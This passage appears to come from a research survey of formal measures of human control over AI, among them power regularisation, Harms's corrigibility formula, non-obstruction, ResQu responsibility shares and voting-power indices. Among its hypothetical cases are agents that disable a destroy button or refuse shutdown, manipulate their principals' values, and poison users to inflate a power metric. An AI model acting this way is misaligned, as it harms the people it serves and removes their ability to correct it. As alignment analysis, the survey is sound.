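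Someone who sides with Carter and Kramer could still find robust control useful for AI. Showing that an AI is unlikely to interfere requires evidence about how it will behave in new situations and after it is changed. Showing that people have robust control requires evidence only about what the AI can do. That evidence may be easier to get for a robot with a physical off switch than for a program that runs on many computers.

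### Penalising power over others

Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to avoid depending on what other agents might do. They measure the power of agent j over agent i by how much j could cost i with a single hostile action:

power = i's expected reward if everyone follows their policies − i's expected reward if j first takes the action that is worst for i

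After that one action, j goes back to its usual policy. Each agent then maximises

task reward − λ × power of others over it

where λ sets how much reward the agent will give up to be less exposed. Suppose an agent can choose an action worth 3, which another agent could reduce to 0, or an action worth 2 whatever the other does. The first scores 3 − 3λ and the second scores 2, so the agent plays safe when λ is above 1/3. If there are several other agents, it averages their power.

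The penalty has to apply in every possible situation, including unexpected ones. If it applied only at the start, agents would have no reason to protect themselves once one of them had misbehaved, so they would trust that agent more than before. Li and Dennis also prove that there is always an equilibrium, in which each agent balances reward and exposure as well as it can given the others' policies.

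They tested two ways of training such agents. *Sample-based power regularization* (SBPR) replaces another agent's action with a hostile one with probability λ at each step, so that the learner experiences the consequences. *Power regularization via intrinsic motivation* (PRIM) calculates at every step how much a hostile action would harm the learner and subtracts λ times that amount from its reward. PRIM gives a steadier signal when λ is small, but it needs a simulator that can return to a situation and try a different action.

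The main test was a simulated kitchen based on the video game Overcooked. One cook has onions and the other tomatoes, and each soup needs three of the same ingredient. The cooks share a nearby pot, and each also has a private pot further away. They make eight soups if both use their private pots and nine if one uses the shared pot, but then the other can ruin a soup by adding the wrong ingredient. In a more dangerous version, mixing the ingredients causes an explosion and a 100,000-point penalty.

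| Kitchen and training method | Task reward | Power over first cook | Power over second cook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, task reward only | 104.9 | 217 | 204 |
| Ordinary, SBPR | 94.2 | 118 | 71 |
| Ordinary, PRIM | 94.4 | 86 | 77 |
| Explosive, task reward only | 104.7 | 139,950 | 242,364 |
| Explosive, SBPR | 105.0 | 297,351 | 78,370 |
| Explosive, PRIM | 94.2 | 138 | 132 |

In the ordinary kitchen, with λ at 0.25, PRIM reduced each cook's power over the other by about 60 percent and lowered the reward by about 10 percent. In the explosive kitchen λ was 0.0001, so under SBPR the cooks encountered a hostile action only about once in 10,000 steps and kept using the shared pot. PRIM avoided the danger with the same modest loss of reward.

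All the cooks were programs with a shared reward. The measure also covers only one hostile step at a time, so an AI that needed three hostile steps to lock someone in might seem to have little power over them at the start. Li and Dennis leave longer deviations to future work. *The Power in Communication* (Piazza, Behzadan and Sarkadi, 2024) extends the measure to messages by calculating how much worse an agent would do if it received the most harmful message instead of the actual one. A similar calculation could estimate how much a person depends on an AI's advice.

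Under this measure, an agent also has no power over others if all its actions are equally bad for them. A robot that had locked a person in and could no longer let them out would therefore have no power over them, because nothing it did could make any further difference. Reducing an AI's power over people is not enough to protect them, since the AI could reduce its power by leaving them permanently worse off.

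### When useful help counts as lost control

A designer could adapt the penalty to protect a person from an AI by subtracting power at discretion from the AI's score:

score = expected power − λ × (expected power − robust control)

The robot that lets a person bring about eight outcomes but could withdraw its help scores 3 − 2λ. Suppose it could instead hand over tools that let the person bring about four outcomes alone. The person would then have 2 bits of empowerment that the robot couldn't take back, for a score of 2. The robot hands over the tools if λ is above 1/2 and keeps operating them itself if λ is below 1/2.

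If the robot has no tools to hand over, it can only help or withhold help, and withholding scores 1. When λ is 1, the score equals robust control, so the robot gains nothing by helping. When λ is greater than 1, it scores higher by refusing. Under a pure worst-case measure, help that someone could withdraw therefore adds nothing to the score, and that would include most of what people get from doctors or power stations.

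The worst-case measure also gives no guidance when the worst case is equally bad whatever the AI does. If an AI is so capable that it could always leave people with no options, their robust control is zero whether the AI helps them or not. Republican theory faces a similar difficulty with human groups. Lovett and Pettit, in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, respond to Thomas Simpson's argument that a people able to control its state could also dominate every individual in it. Hardly anyone would have any control if it were measured by the worst that everyone else might do together.

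Heitzig and Potham suggest a less extreme remedy, in which the robot plans on the assumption that at each step it has some chance of breaking down, perhaps for good. In the tools example, with the same settings as in the button table, the robot hands over the tools if it assumes a chance of permanent failure above about 0.5 percent per step. They recommend a rate above 1 − γ, which is 1 percent here, so their robot would hand over the tools. It would still help in ways it couldn't make permanent, because that help is useful while it lasts.

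They also suggest that the robot plan for a small chance of turning hostile, after which it would try to minimise people's power. This resembles SBPR, except that the hostility could be permanent. The robot would then have a reason to give people things that a hostile version of itself couldn't take away, such as skills or a destroy button out of its reach.

Heitzig and Potham don't work out whether this would change their result about the destroy button. Changing the result would probably also require a different model of the person. If people are as likely to destroy a helpful robot as a hostile one, the button may still deprive them of more help than it saves. The robot has much less reason to disable the button if people press it mainly when the robot has turned hostile.

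## An assistant measured by whether its principal's wishes decide the outcome

A stop button gives people power because they press it when they want the machine to stop, so the machine's behaviour follows from what they want. In 2024 Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, based a measure of power on that link, intended as part of a formal definition of corrigibility. Turner's policy-modification corrigibility measures how much choice people have over an AI's later policy, whereas Harms asks whether the AI's principal, the person it serves and answers to, does better by acting on their own values than on values drawn at random.

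### The formula and a food order

power = average of v(outcome if the person acts on v) − average of v(outcome if the person acts on v′)

Here v is one set of values the person might have, written as a function that gives every possible outcome a number. A second set, v′, is drawn independently of v from the same fixed distribution, Q, and both averages run over all such pairs. Both terms use v to score the outcome, so the formula compares acting on v with acting on values unrelated to it.

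Suppose a person orders dinner through an assistant. They are equally likely to want pizza or cake, and dinner is worth 1 if they get what they want and 0 if they don't. If the assistant is obedient, acting on v always earns 1, while acting on v′ earns 0.5 on average because it leads to the dish that v favours only half the time. The person's power is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If the assistant makes them order pizza whatever they want, both terms are 0.5 and their power is 0. Harms made much the same point when a reader asked why an AI wouldn't steer people towards orders that were easy to fill.

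Harms's main example is a queen, Alice, who values pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50, on a scale from −100 to 100. She orders her favourite 90 percent of the time. With clumsy servants, who bring what she ordered 70 percent of the time, her power is about 31. With servants who never make mistakes, it rises to about 57. A third set of servants ignores her orders and reads her body language instead, so that they always bring her favourite. Her power is zero, even though she eats better than before.

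The difference between the two terms is zero because, in both, everything about the person except their action follows v′, including their body language. Servants who respond only to body language therefore serve the same food in both terms.

Empowerment gives different answers. The table compares four assistants, assuming two equally likely wishes and a person who can't control their facial expression.

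| What the assistant does | Person gets what they want | Empowerment | Harms's power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serves what the person orders | 100% | 1 bit | 0.5 |
| Serves what the person orders, but talks everyone into ordering pizza | 50% | 1 bit | 0 |
| Ignores the order and reads the wish from the person's face | 100% | 0 bits | 0 |
| Always serves the dish the person didn't order | 0% | 1 bit | −0.5 |

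In the second row, the person could still have ordered cake, so their empowerment is intact, but their wishes no longer affect what they eat. The last row is the crossed-wires case, which goal revelation failed to detect. Harms's measure scores outcomes by the person's values, so it does detect the problem. If the person noticed the swap and ordered the other dish, their power would return to 0.5.

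Empowerment also counts outcomes that nobody wants. If the assistant added six inedible dishes to the menu, the person's empowerment would rise from 1 bit to 3, while their power would stay at 0.5 as long as Q gave no weight to wanting those dishes. But Harms defines Q as a distribution over all possible values, with more weight on simpler ones, not as a description of what people actually want. If Q gave equal weight to wanting each of the eight dishes, power would rise to 1 − 1/8 = 0.875, even though the new dishes would still be useless to someone who only ever wants pizza or cake.

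### Changing what people want

Harms chose such an unrealistic Q so that an AI could not raise a person's measured power by changing their tastes. If the formula used people's real tastes, and a person wanted pizza 90 percent of the time, two independent draws would agree 82 percent of the time. The person's power under an obedient assistant would then be only 1 − 0.82 = 0.18, and an AI could raise it to 0.5 by making the person's taste as random as a coin toss.

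Fixing Q in advance removes that incentive, but it doesn't make the AI reluctant to change people's values. If a treatment helped someone give clearer orders and also altered what they cared about, the measure would count only the clearer orders. Harms called an AI that would reshape its principal in this way "really bad", and he labelled his whole framework "faux". He also noted that nothing in the formula keeps the AI safe when its beliefs about the world are wrong, makes it warn people about problems they haven't foreseen, or specifies what it should do if its principal dies.

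His proposed correction multiplies two factors:

score = (power if the AI acts − power if the AI does nothing) × similarity

Similarity compares the values the person is likely to have in the two cases. It is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they don't overlap. One version Harms suggests is e^(−D), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the same quantity that Jaques and colleagues used for their influence bonus.

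This penalizes manipulation but doesn't forbid it. Shifting someone from liking pizza and cake equally to a 90 percent preference for pizza gives a similarity of about 0.69. If the shift also raised the gain in power from 0.3 to 0.45, the score would rise from 0.30 to 0.31, and the AI would go ahead. Manipulation also improves the score when the AI has reduced someone's power, because the gain in power is then negative and changing the person's values brings the product closer to zero.

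The more serious problem is that the formula compares the person's tastes with those they would have had if the AI had done nothing. People change their minds for good reasons, but an AI that taught someone the history of philosophy would lose points if the lessons had any effect. It would also lose points for protecting people. Suppose a propagandist is about to turn a person with an even taste into one who prefers pizza 90 percent of the time. If the AI stops the propagandist, the person's taste stays as it was, but it differs from what it would have been without the AI. Similarity falls to 0.6, and the AI loses 40 percent of its score. It would lose nothing by standing aside, or by doing the propagandist's work if somebody else had got in the way. Krakovna and colleagues' agent put the rescued vase back on the conveyor belt for the same reason.

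One reader raised this objection in the online discussion and added that it applied even if the principal asked for protection. Harms agreed and added that the AI couldn't even let people use a general tool it had given them, such as a fortress, to keep manipulators out. The reader had been sceptical of earlier plans for corrigible AI because they promised to avoid the problem of understanding human values. The reader found it hard to see how an AI could be stopped from manipulating values that nobody understands, and saw essentially no progress on this. Harms conceded that his formula needs the AI to have at least a rough understanding of human values, but he still thought corrigibility avoided having to specify them in advance.

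He also offered a partial repair, in which the AI has a tiny chance each minute of freezing for that minute. The formula would compare the person's values with what they would be if the AI had just frozen, instead of with a world where it had never acted. A minute's inaction hardly changes anybody's values, so the AI could build the fortress on request. But a patient manipulator could change someone's values a little each minute and lose very little at any step, which seems a considerable drawback.

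Another reader suggested that each instruction should carry a budget of approved influence, so that an AI asked to teach philosophy could influence the pupil as much as an ordinary teacher would. Harms liked the idea but worried that the AI might, for example, let a propagandist use the budget in exchange for resources.

### Obeying now and obeying later

Harms tested the formula on a short game in which the AI acts, the person acts and the AI responds. Even if the AI knows that the person wants it switched off, it doesn't shut down on its first move, because it couldn't then respond to any other instruction. Instead, it helps the person express what they want, and shuts down when they tell it to.

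The measure works less well in longer games. If the score is an average over many time steps, with each step's principal counting equally, a command to make paperclips on the first day still affects what the AI does years later, however often the person takes it back. The AI may also refuse to shut down, because that would leave the person's future selves without an obedient AI. Since Q is fixed, it has to assume that those future selves could want anything, so no evidence about the person's plans would change its decision. Heitzig and Potham's robot disabled its destroy button for a similar reason. Harms proposed giving most of the weight to the moment the AI believes is the present, though he regarded this as a starting point for more work.

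### The minus sign

In 2025 Harms announced a much worse flaw in the formula. An AI can raise the difference between the two terms by shrinking the second, which it can do by ruining things for people who act on their own values.

The dinner example shows how. Suppose the assistant has a third option, poison, which is worth −1 whatever the person wants. The assistant hears the person's order and reads their face. It serves what the person ordered if the order and the face disagree, and serves poison if they agree.

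In the first term, the order follows v and the face follows v′. They agree half the time, which gives −1, and disagree half the time, which gives 1, so the average is 0. In the second term, both follow v′, so they always agree and the average is −1. The person's power is 0 − (−1) = 1, twice what the obedient assistant gives them. In practice, people's orders usually match their wishes, so this assistant would poison nearly everyone.

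Dropping the second term removes the incentive to poison people. But when an order is ambiguous, the AI would then do whatever most of the possible values favour, and Harms feared that this might mean gathering power for itself until somebody cleared up the ambiguity. One reader proposed halving the second term. With two dishes, obedience then scores higher than poisoning (0.75 against 0.5), but with four equally likely wishes, poisoning scores higher (1 against 0.875). Harms also considered having the face in the second term follow a third, unrelated set of values. This removes the incentive to poison in the dinner example, but he disliked the added complexity and the minus sign that remained.

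He concluded that the formula was useful only as a cautionary tale. As far as he knew, none of his colleagues at MIRI had checked it seriously, and the other researchers who read it hadn't noticed the problem. He had warned from the start that nobody should put such a formula at the centre of an AI's training, and its failure seems to support that warning. The formula failed as something an AI could safely maximise, but the idea behind it, that people have power when their wishes make a difference, still stands.

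### Non-obstruction

Turner had earlier proposed a test that doesn't ask how people's wishes take effect. An AI is *non-obstructive* if

V(P, AI on) ≥ V(P, AI off), for every goal P in a chosen set

where V is how well a person would do if they pursued goal P in the way they actually would, mistakes included. In Turner's example, a person who leaves the AI off can choose between doughnuts and dogs. If they turn it on, the AI alone chooses between pancakes, doughnuts and dogs. Whatever it picks, it obstructs somebody. Pancakes are fine for a person who likes them best, but everyone else would have done better with the AI off.

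The test scores each goal separately, so a large gain on one can't make up for a loss on another. It also catches some manipulation. An AI that talked a cake lover into wanting pizza would fail, because the test still scores the result by the original goal. The poisoning assistant fails as well. But someone has to choose the set of goals, and Turner would leave out torture, for example. The test also assumes that a person already has a definite goal, and Turner accepts that it may not make sense otherwise.

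Turner and Harms disagree about the assistant that reads faces. It passes Turner's test because it gives people what they want, but Harms's measure assigns its principal zero power. Turner argues that what matters is whether people can get what they want, and that being able to correct an AI is mainly a safeguard, since nobody can be sure beforehand that an AI is non-obstructive. Harms objects that a machine confident that it knows its principal's wishes won't stop when told to.

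Harms's position is stronger when the machine is fallible. Suppose a person cooking alone gets the dinner they want 60 percent of the time, and the face-reading assistant is right 90 percent of the time. The assistant passes the non-obstruction test for both wishes, yet when it is wrong, the person cannot overrule it. Non-obstruction would let an AI take over any task it does better than unaided people.

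The comparison with the AI switched off also brings back the problem of choosing a baseline. Turner points out that if a hostile AI would soon kill everyone anyway, an AI that killed them first would count as non-obstructive.

### Training a model to have this one goal

Harms's broader proposal, which doesn't depend on the formula, is that developers should make corrigibility an AI's only goal. He argues that any other goal gives it a reason to resist correction. In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, Potham and Harms (2025) describe what this would require of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's AI assistants. Such a model would accept shutdown or changes to its goals without resistance, explain its reasoning and possible faults, and ask for guidance before doing anything irreversible. It would not want to preserve any goal except corrigibility.

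Potham and Harms apply this standard literally. If a principal tells the model to throw away all the food in the pantry and it gives the unexpired cans to a food bank, they count that as a failure, because the model is pursuing something other than its principal's power to direct it. They also count it as a failure when a model refuses to write a pamphlet denying the Holocaust.

Such a model is only as safe as the person in charge of it, so the paper calls for certified principals, audits, legal liability and technical limits that block certain harmful actions whatever the principal orders. These limits are hard to reconcile with the single goal, because a model that enforced them itself would be refusing orders, which counts as a failure in the paper's examples. The limits would probably have to come from a separate system.

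The research plan has four phases:

1. Train models to be corrigible, using written examples, human or AI feedback, and reinforcement learning on a formal measure of corrigibility.
2. Repeat the successful methods on models from 7 billion to more than 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), to see whether corrigibility survives as models grow.
3. Give a corrigible model detailed instructions for serving other people, then have the principal issue a conflicting order and check that the new order prevails.
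4. Look for hidden resistance, such as a model that only pretends to comply or that slowly takes power from its principal.

Potham and Harms cite Harms's 2024 work for the formal measure in the first phase, but Harms disowned that work's central formula later in 2025. The other training methods don't need the measure. The third phase tests most directly whether the principal's current wishes decide what the model does, though passing would show only that the model defers now, not that it would have to keep deferring.

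The plan also relies on the hypothesis that corrigibility reinforces itself, because a nearly corrigible model should help people fix its remaining faults. Harms has since become less confident of this. A small change to a model's parameters may greatly change its corrigibility, and developers may run out of visible faults to correct long before the model is reliable.

The paper reports no experiments. In a podcast interview with Wiblin, Harms said effectively nobody was working on corrigibility full-time. He also called his own plan extremely dangerous and said slowing down AI development would be much wiser if it were possible.

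## An operator and an alarm: the human share of responsibility

Potham and Harms want an AI that carries out its principal's orders, but many people who are officially in charge of a machine wait for its signal and then decide whether to act on it. For example, a factory inspector sees a red light and rejects an item, or a doctor reads a program's finding and signs it off. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) proposes a way to calculate the person's share of causal responsibility in such cases, meaning how much they actually contribute to the outcome. This share may differ from the duties in their job description and from the blame they deserve.

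### The uncertainty an alarm leaves

An arbitration rule sets each side's share of control while the device is running. ResQu instead works out the human share from how often each signal leads to each decision:

human share = H(X | Y) / H(X)

X is the operator's decision and Y is the alarm's signal. H(X) is the total uncertainty about the decision, and H(X | Y) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the signal. The human share of responsibility is H(X | Y) / H(X), and the machine's share is the rest, I(X; Y) / H(X). In more complicated systems, Y includes everything the automation senses, infers and recommends.

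Suppose an alarm shows red or green equally often, and an operator then rejects or accepts an item. The operator's share of responsibility is the fraction of the uncertainty about the decision that remains once the alarm is known. An operator who always follows the alarm has a share of 0. One who departs from it at random one time in ten leaves −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.47 bits out of 1, a share of 47 percent. One who ignores the alarm and tosses a coin has a share of 100 percent.

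The table also shows how often each operator would be right if half the items were defective and the alarm were right 90 percent of the time.

| What the operator does | Human share | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Always follows the alarm | 0% | 90% |
| Departs from it at random one time in ten | 47% | 82% |
| Departs from it exactly when it is wrong | 47% | 100% |
| Tosses a coin | 100% | 50% |
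| Always does the opposite | 0% | 10% |

The erratic operator and the expert have the same score, so people can raise their share by being unpredictable as well as by using good judgment. This is because the model assumes that anything the automation's signals don't explain must come from the human. If a faulty switch reversed one decision in ten, an operator who always obeyed the alarm would be assigned 47 percent of the responsibility, despite having no part in the reversals.

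An inspector who ignores the alarm does not always score 100 percent either. One who never looked at it and judged every item correctly would agree with it 90 percent of the time and so score 47 percent. Douer and Meyer describe the quantity as the person's *unique* contribution, which excludes any work that the alarm duplicates.

All five operators have 1 bit of empowerment, because each could press either button whatever the alarm showed. ResQu measures how people use that freedom, so it is closer to effective empowerment.

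### Better and worse alarms

To predict the human share of responsibility, Douer and Meyer assume a rational operator who has some information of their own and knows how good the alarm is. The better the alarm, the more closely such an operator follows it. They measure how well the operator and the alarm can each tell two kinds of item apart by *sensitivity*, the number of standard deviations between the average readings for the two kinds. If the alarm's sensitivity is more than twice the operator's, the human share falls below 20 percent, and at more than three times it is close to zero.

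Douer and Meyer's main example is a weapon that finds and classifies targets by itself. In one version it fires only if the operator approves, and in another it fires unless the operator stops it. The human share of responsibility is the same in both, as long as the operator has enough time to decide. They conclude that policies of keeping a "human in the loop" can mislead, because they specify the person's role in the process without specifying what the person contributes.

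In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) tested the predictions on 60 students who played factory inspectors. On each trial, the students saw a rectangle and the alarm's red or green light, then decided whether the item was defective. Defective items were taller on average, but the heights overlapped. The rectangles were hard to tell apart for half the students and easier for the other half. Every student did 100 trials with a poor alarm and 100 with a good one, half of them practice. Students earned one point for a correct decision, lost one for rejecting an intact item and lost two for accepting a defective item.

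The percentages in the first two columns show how often the student or the alarm would be right working alone. Students rated their own contribution from 1 to 7.

| Student alone | Alarm alone | Best human share in theory | Measured human share | Contribution students felt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 69% | 69% | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| 69% | 87% | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| 87% | 69% | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| 87% | 87% | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

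The measured shares followed the predicted order, but students with hard rectangles and a good alarm took almost four times the share they should have. Their combined sensitivity was 2.0, compared with 2.3 for the alarm alone, so they would have done better to obey it. Douer and Meyer attribute this to overconfidence, because the students adjusted their standard for a defect too little when the light changed. The share alone couldn't have distinguished overconfidence from careless clicking, which would also have raised it.

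In a second experiment, 30 students classified rectangles that were hard to tell apart, using two alarms that were equally sensitive but set differently. The more cautious alarm caught 99.6 percent of defects but also flagged 65 percent of intact items. In theory, the best human share rose from 12 percent with the ordinary setting to 73 percent with the cautious one, and the measured share rose from 43 to 85 percent. A person may therefore contribute more when the alarm's designer weighs mistakes differently, even if the alarm is much better at telling items apart.

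Across the six conditions in the two experiments, the correlation between the theoretical and measured shares was 0.98. This shows that the model predicts which conditions have higher shares, but not that it predicts how large the shares are. The theoretical shares ranged from 12 to 87 percent, while the measured shares ranged only from 43 to 85 percent.

### How people judge the operator

The students' sense of their own contribution also had a correlation of 0.94 with the measured shares. That sense seemed to depend more on how good they thought the alarm was than on what they had done.

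Participants also answered a separate question about whether a human aided by the system "remains responsible" for the classification. In the first experiment, students with hard rectangles and the good alarm rated this 4.3 out of 7, though they rated their own contribution at 2.5. Douer and Meyer put the two sets of answers on a common scale and concluded that people judge others much as they judge themselves. Given the question's wording, though, students may have thought that someone could contribute little and still be responsible.

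In *Judging One’s Own or Another Person’s Responsibility in Interactions With Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2020), 30 students did the task, all with hard rectangles, while 30 others watched. Those doing the task again took too large a share with the good alarm, 49 percent instead of 12. Their error rates imply that they were right about 81 percent of the time, when obeying the alarm would have made them right 87 percent of the time. They rated their own contribution at 4.5 with the poor alarm and 2.5 with the good one. The observers' ratings of that contribution differed less between the alarms, at 4.2 and 3.1.

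Managers may make the same mistake. In *Operator responsibility for outcomes*, Douer, Redlich and Meyer applied the model to a common fault in a dairy's control room and found that managers held the operators more responsible for bad outcomes than the calculation justified. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* similarly reports that people blame these drivers even for crashes they could not reasonably have avoided.

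Outsiders do hold the human somewhat less responsible when they are told plainly what the machine did. In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, 300 people read about a legal decision with low, moderate or high AI involvement. Their average rating of the human's responsibility, out of 7, was 5.56 for low involvement, 4.44 for moderate and 3.87 for high. This drop is not surprising, because the stories described how much authority the human had.

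### Meaningful human control

The demand for *meaningful human control* comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, agree with Douer and Meyer that a person who presses a button whenever a light comes on doesn't have such control. They also argue that a large causal contribution is not enough for it, and they set two conditions that have little to do with the size of anyone's share.

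*Tracking* requires the whole system, people and machines together, to respond to the relevant human reasons and the relevant facts. This includes how the system would respond if circumstances were different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that classified photographs of wolves and huskies correctly by detecting snow in the background. It would have labeled a husky in the snow as a wolf, so it was tracking the wrong thing despite its good record.

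*Tracing* requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them accountable for its effects. The condition is not met if each person has only one of these two kinds of understanding. For example, programmers may know a weapon's limits but assume that the commander is responsible for its use, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the weapon.

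This account can judge the factory inspector very differently from ResQu. Suppose an engineer sets the alarm to reflect how much worse the factory considers a missed defect than a wasted item, knows the alarm's error rates and takes responsibility for them. ResQu counts the engineer's settings as part of the automation and gives an inspector who always obeys the alarm a share of zero, yet the factory's decisions could still be under meaningful human control through the engineer. The inspector who tosses a coin has a share of 100 percent but fails the tracking condition, because the coin doesn't respond to defects.

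Douer and Meyer assume that meaningful control requires the human to have some causal responsibility for outcomes. That is reasonable if "the human" can include the engineer, but their formula counts only the operator's responsibility. The philosophers' account can't be calculated from a log, because people have to decide whose reasons are relevant and how reliably the system must respond to them. A commander who knowingly used an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack could also meet both of its conditions, so meeting them doesn't guarantee a good result.

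### A person nominally in charge

If the alarm is always right, an inspector who checks every item will always agree with it and score zero, the same as one who follows it without checking. A low share is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the inspector is rubber-stamping. The two inspectors would behave differently only if the alarm made a mistake, so a factory could tell them apart by planting a few wrong signals.

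*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists other remedies, such as having people record their own judgment before seeing the recommendation, asking them to justify agreement as well as disagreement, and auditing a sample of agreements. The recorded judgments would also show how often the machine changed someone's mind, which ResQu cannot.

These remedies work only if the person has an independent basis for judgment. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws on policing, argues that general-purpose AI undermines that basis by taking over the analysis. A reviewer can find an error in the analysis only by already knowing the right answer or by working it out themselves, which uses up much of the time the AI was supposed to save.

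*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) contrasts how two EU laws treat human involvement. The data protection regulation restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing, while the AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk systems effectively. An official who approves everything is involved in the process but provides no meaningful oversight.

The share also depends on which steps count as part of the decision. *Transparency as Answerability* (2026) describes a hiring process in which a selection meeting works from an AI's ranking and no human sees the candidates below the cut-off. Suppose the AI cuts 100 equally promising applicants to 10 at random, and the meeting then chooses one of the 10 in a way nobody can predict. If the decision starts with the shortlist, the meeting's share is 100 percent. If it starts with all the applicants, the meeting's share is log₂ 10 / log₂ 100,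 or 50 percent, even though the AI alone rejected 90 people.

Unpredictability has also been a problem for recent attempts to measure the human share of a text. Xie and colleagues (2026) proposed measuring the human share as the fraction of a text's unpredictability that the writer's prompt removes. Their score matched 96 percent of people's judgments about which of two texts had the larger human contribution. In *Likelihood Is Not Authorship*, Amin, Lu and Yin (2026) inflated the score by adding eight random codes to a prompt and asking the model to copy them into the article. A prompt with only a title and these codes scored higher than one with the article's key ideas. With one model, the same articles averaged 85 percent human when scored with the full prompt and 15 percent when scored with the codes removed from the prompt.

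ResQu counts as the human share whatever the machine's signals leave unexplained, while the writing score counts whatever the person's prompt explains. Random material can inflate both scores because they count information regardless of its value. Amin and colleagues also prove that if a machine could have written the prompt, any method that uses only the transcript must, in the worst case, be wrong by at least half of the contribution in question.

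*From Formulation to Articulation* (2026), which discusses AI-assisted mathematics, advises against using percentages without stating what they measure. A person may restate a problem in a way that lets an AI prove an intermediate result, which then lets the person finish the proof. Credit for such a proof is hard to divide because each step depends on the one before.

The human's average share of responsibility over many decisions can't establish who was responsible for one accident. Douer and Meyer acknowledged this in 2019 and added separate measures for past events in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023). *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) argues that even a complete record of who contributed what is evidence about accountability, but can't determine whether a contribution was legitimate or who should answer for the harm.

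## Committees with AI members: who can decide an outcome

ResQu divides a decision between one operator and one machine. A board or an electorate has many members, and the result might have been the same if any one of them had been absent. When some members are AI systems, people's power depends on which votes change the result and which groups have enough votes to decide it.

### How much one vote mattered

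Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, measure how far an outcome depended on one party:

degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make that party's choice critical, meaning that a different choice would have changed the outcome. A party whose choice was not a cause of the outcome has a degree of 0.

If a committee passes a motion by 6 votes to 5, any one of the six could have defeated it by switching, so k is 0 and each of them has a degree of responsibility of 1. If the vote is 11 to 0, five other members would have to switch, making it 6 to 5, before one member's switch could defeat the motion, so k is 5 and each member has a degree of 1/6. Unlike ResQu's shares, these degrees don't have to add up to 1, and in the 6 to 5 vote they add up to 6.

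The formula counts the changes needed to make a vote critical but doesn't account for how likely those changes are. In an example from *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), one voter controls 1,000 votes and another controls one, and both support the winner. If the larger voter can split its votes, a 500–500 split would make the single vote critical, so the smaller voter has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. A person with one vote on a committee where an AI held 1,000 would get the same score, even if the AI hardly ever split its votes.

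Calculating a degree of responsibility also requires knowing how everyone acted. For someone who doesn't know, Chockler and Halpern average the degree of responsibility over the possibilities and call the result *blame*. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner. Only one rifle has live bullets, and none of the marksmen knows which. The marksman with that rifle has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

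### How often a vote would decide

Voting-power indices average over the ways members might vote, before any votes are cast. The best known is named after John Banzhaf, an American lawyer who criticised weighted voting in the 1960s. A member's Banzhaf index is the probability that their vote would decide the result if every other member were equally likely to vote either way.

A member can have many votes but no power by this measure. In 1964, North Hempstead had 21 of the 115 votes on the county board of Nassau, New York. A majority required 58 votes, and the three largest members had 31, 31 and 28. Any two of those three could win without North Hempstead. One of them voting with all the smaller members, including North Hempstead, had at most 56 votes and would lose, so North Hempstead's index was zero.

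Suppose two people, Ana and Ben, run a charitable fund and approve a grant only if more than half of the votes are in favour. They then give an AI system one vote, and later a second and a third.

| AI's votes | Ana's index | Ben's index | AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

When the AI has two of the four votes, a grant needs three, so no grant passes unless the AI votes yes. Ana's vote then changes the outcome only if the AI votes yes and Ben votes no, which is one case in four. With three votes, the AI decides every outcome, although Ana and Ben still vote.

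If Ana sees the other votes before casting her own, she has 1 bit of empowerment over the result when her vote is decisive and none when it isn't, so her average empowerment in bits equals her index. She has less if she has to vote first. For example, when Ana, Ben and the AI have one vote each, she has 0.5 bits if she votes last but only about 0.19 if she votes without knowing what the others will do.

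The AI's first vote leaves Ana's index at 1/2, but she can no longer block a grant on her own. Ben and the AI can now approve one against her wishes, and she and the AI can approve one against Ben's. The index also assumes that members vote independently. If Ana had set up the AI to vote as she does, she would decide every outcome, yet she and Ben would each still have an index of 1/2.

### The RAND model

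Voting-power indices, like Heitzig and Potham's total, are based on the power of individuals. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, start from groups instead. Their report for RAND, an American policy research organisation, uses social choice theory, the mathematics of collective decisions.

A *decisive coalition* is a group whose agreement is enough to settle a collective choice. *Fuzzy Arrovian Theorems when preferences are complete* (2021) gives a formal definition, which requires this to hold for every pair of options. A *minimal coalition* is a decisive coalition that would stop being decisive if any member left. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

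They describe three ways in which people can lose collective control:

- **Disenfranchisement:** fewer people take part in decisions.
- **AI enfranchisement:** AI systems gain decision-making power, which changes who belongs to the decisive coalitions.
- **Agenda control:** AI systems shape which options reach the people who decide.

A committee of five people that decides by majority has ten minimal coalitions, each with three members. If two people leave and are not replaced, there are three minimal coalitions of two. Disenfranchisement therefore changes the size and number of the coalitions. If AI systems take over any number of the seats instead, there are still ten minimal coalitions of three, and only their composition changes.

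| People | AI members | All-human minimal coalitions | Mixed | All-AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
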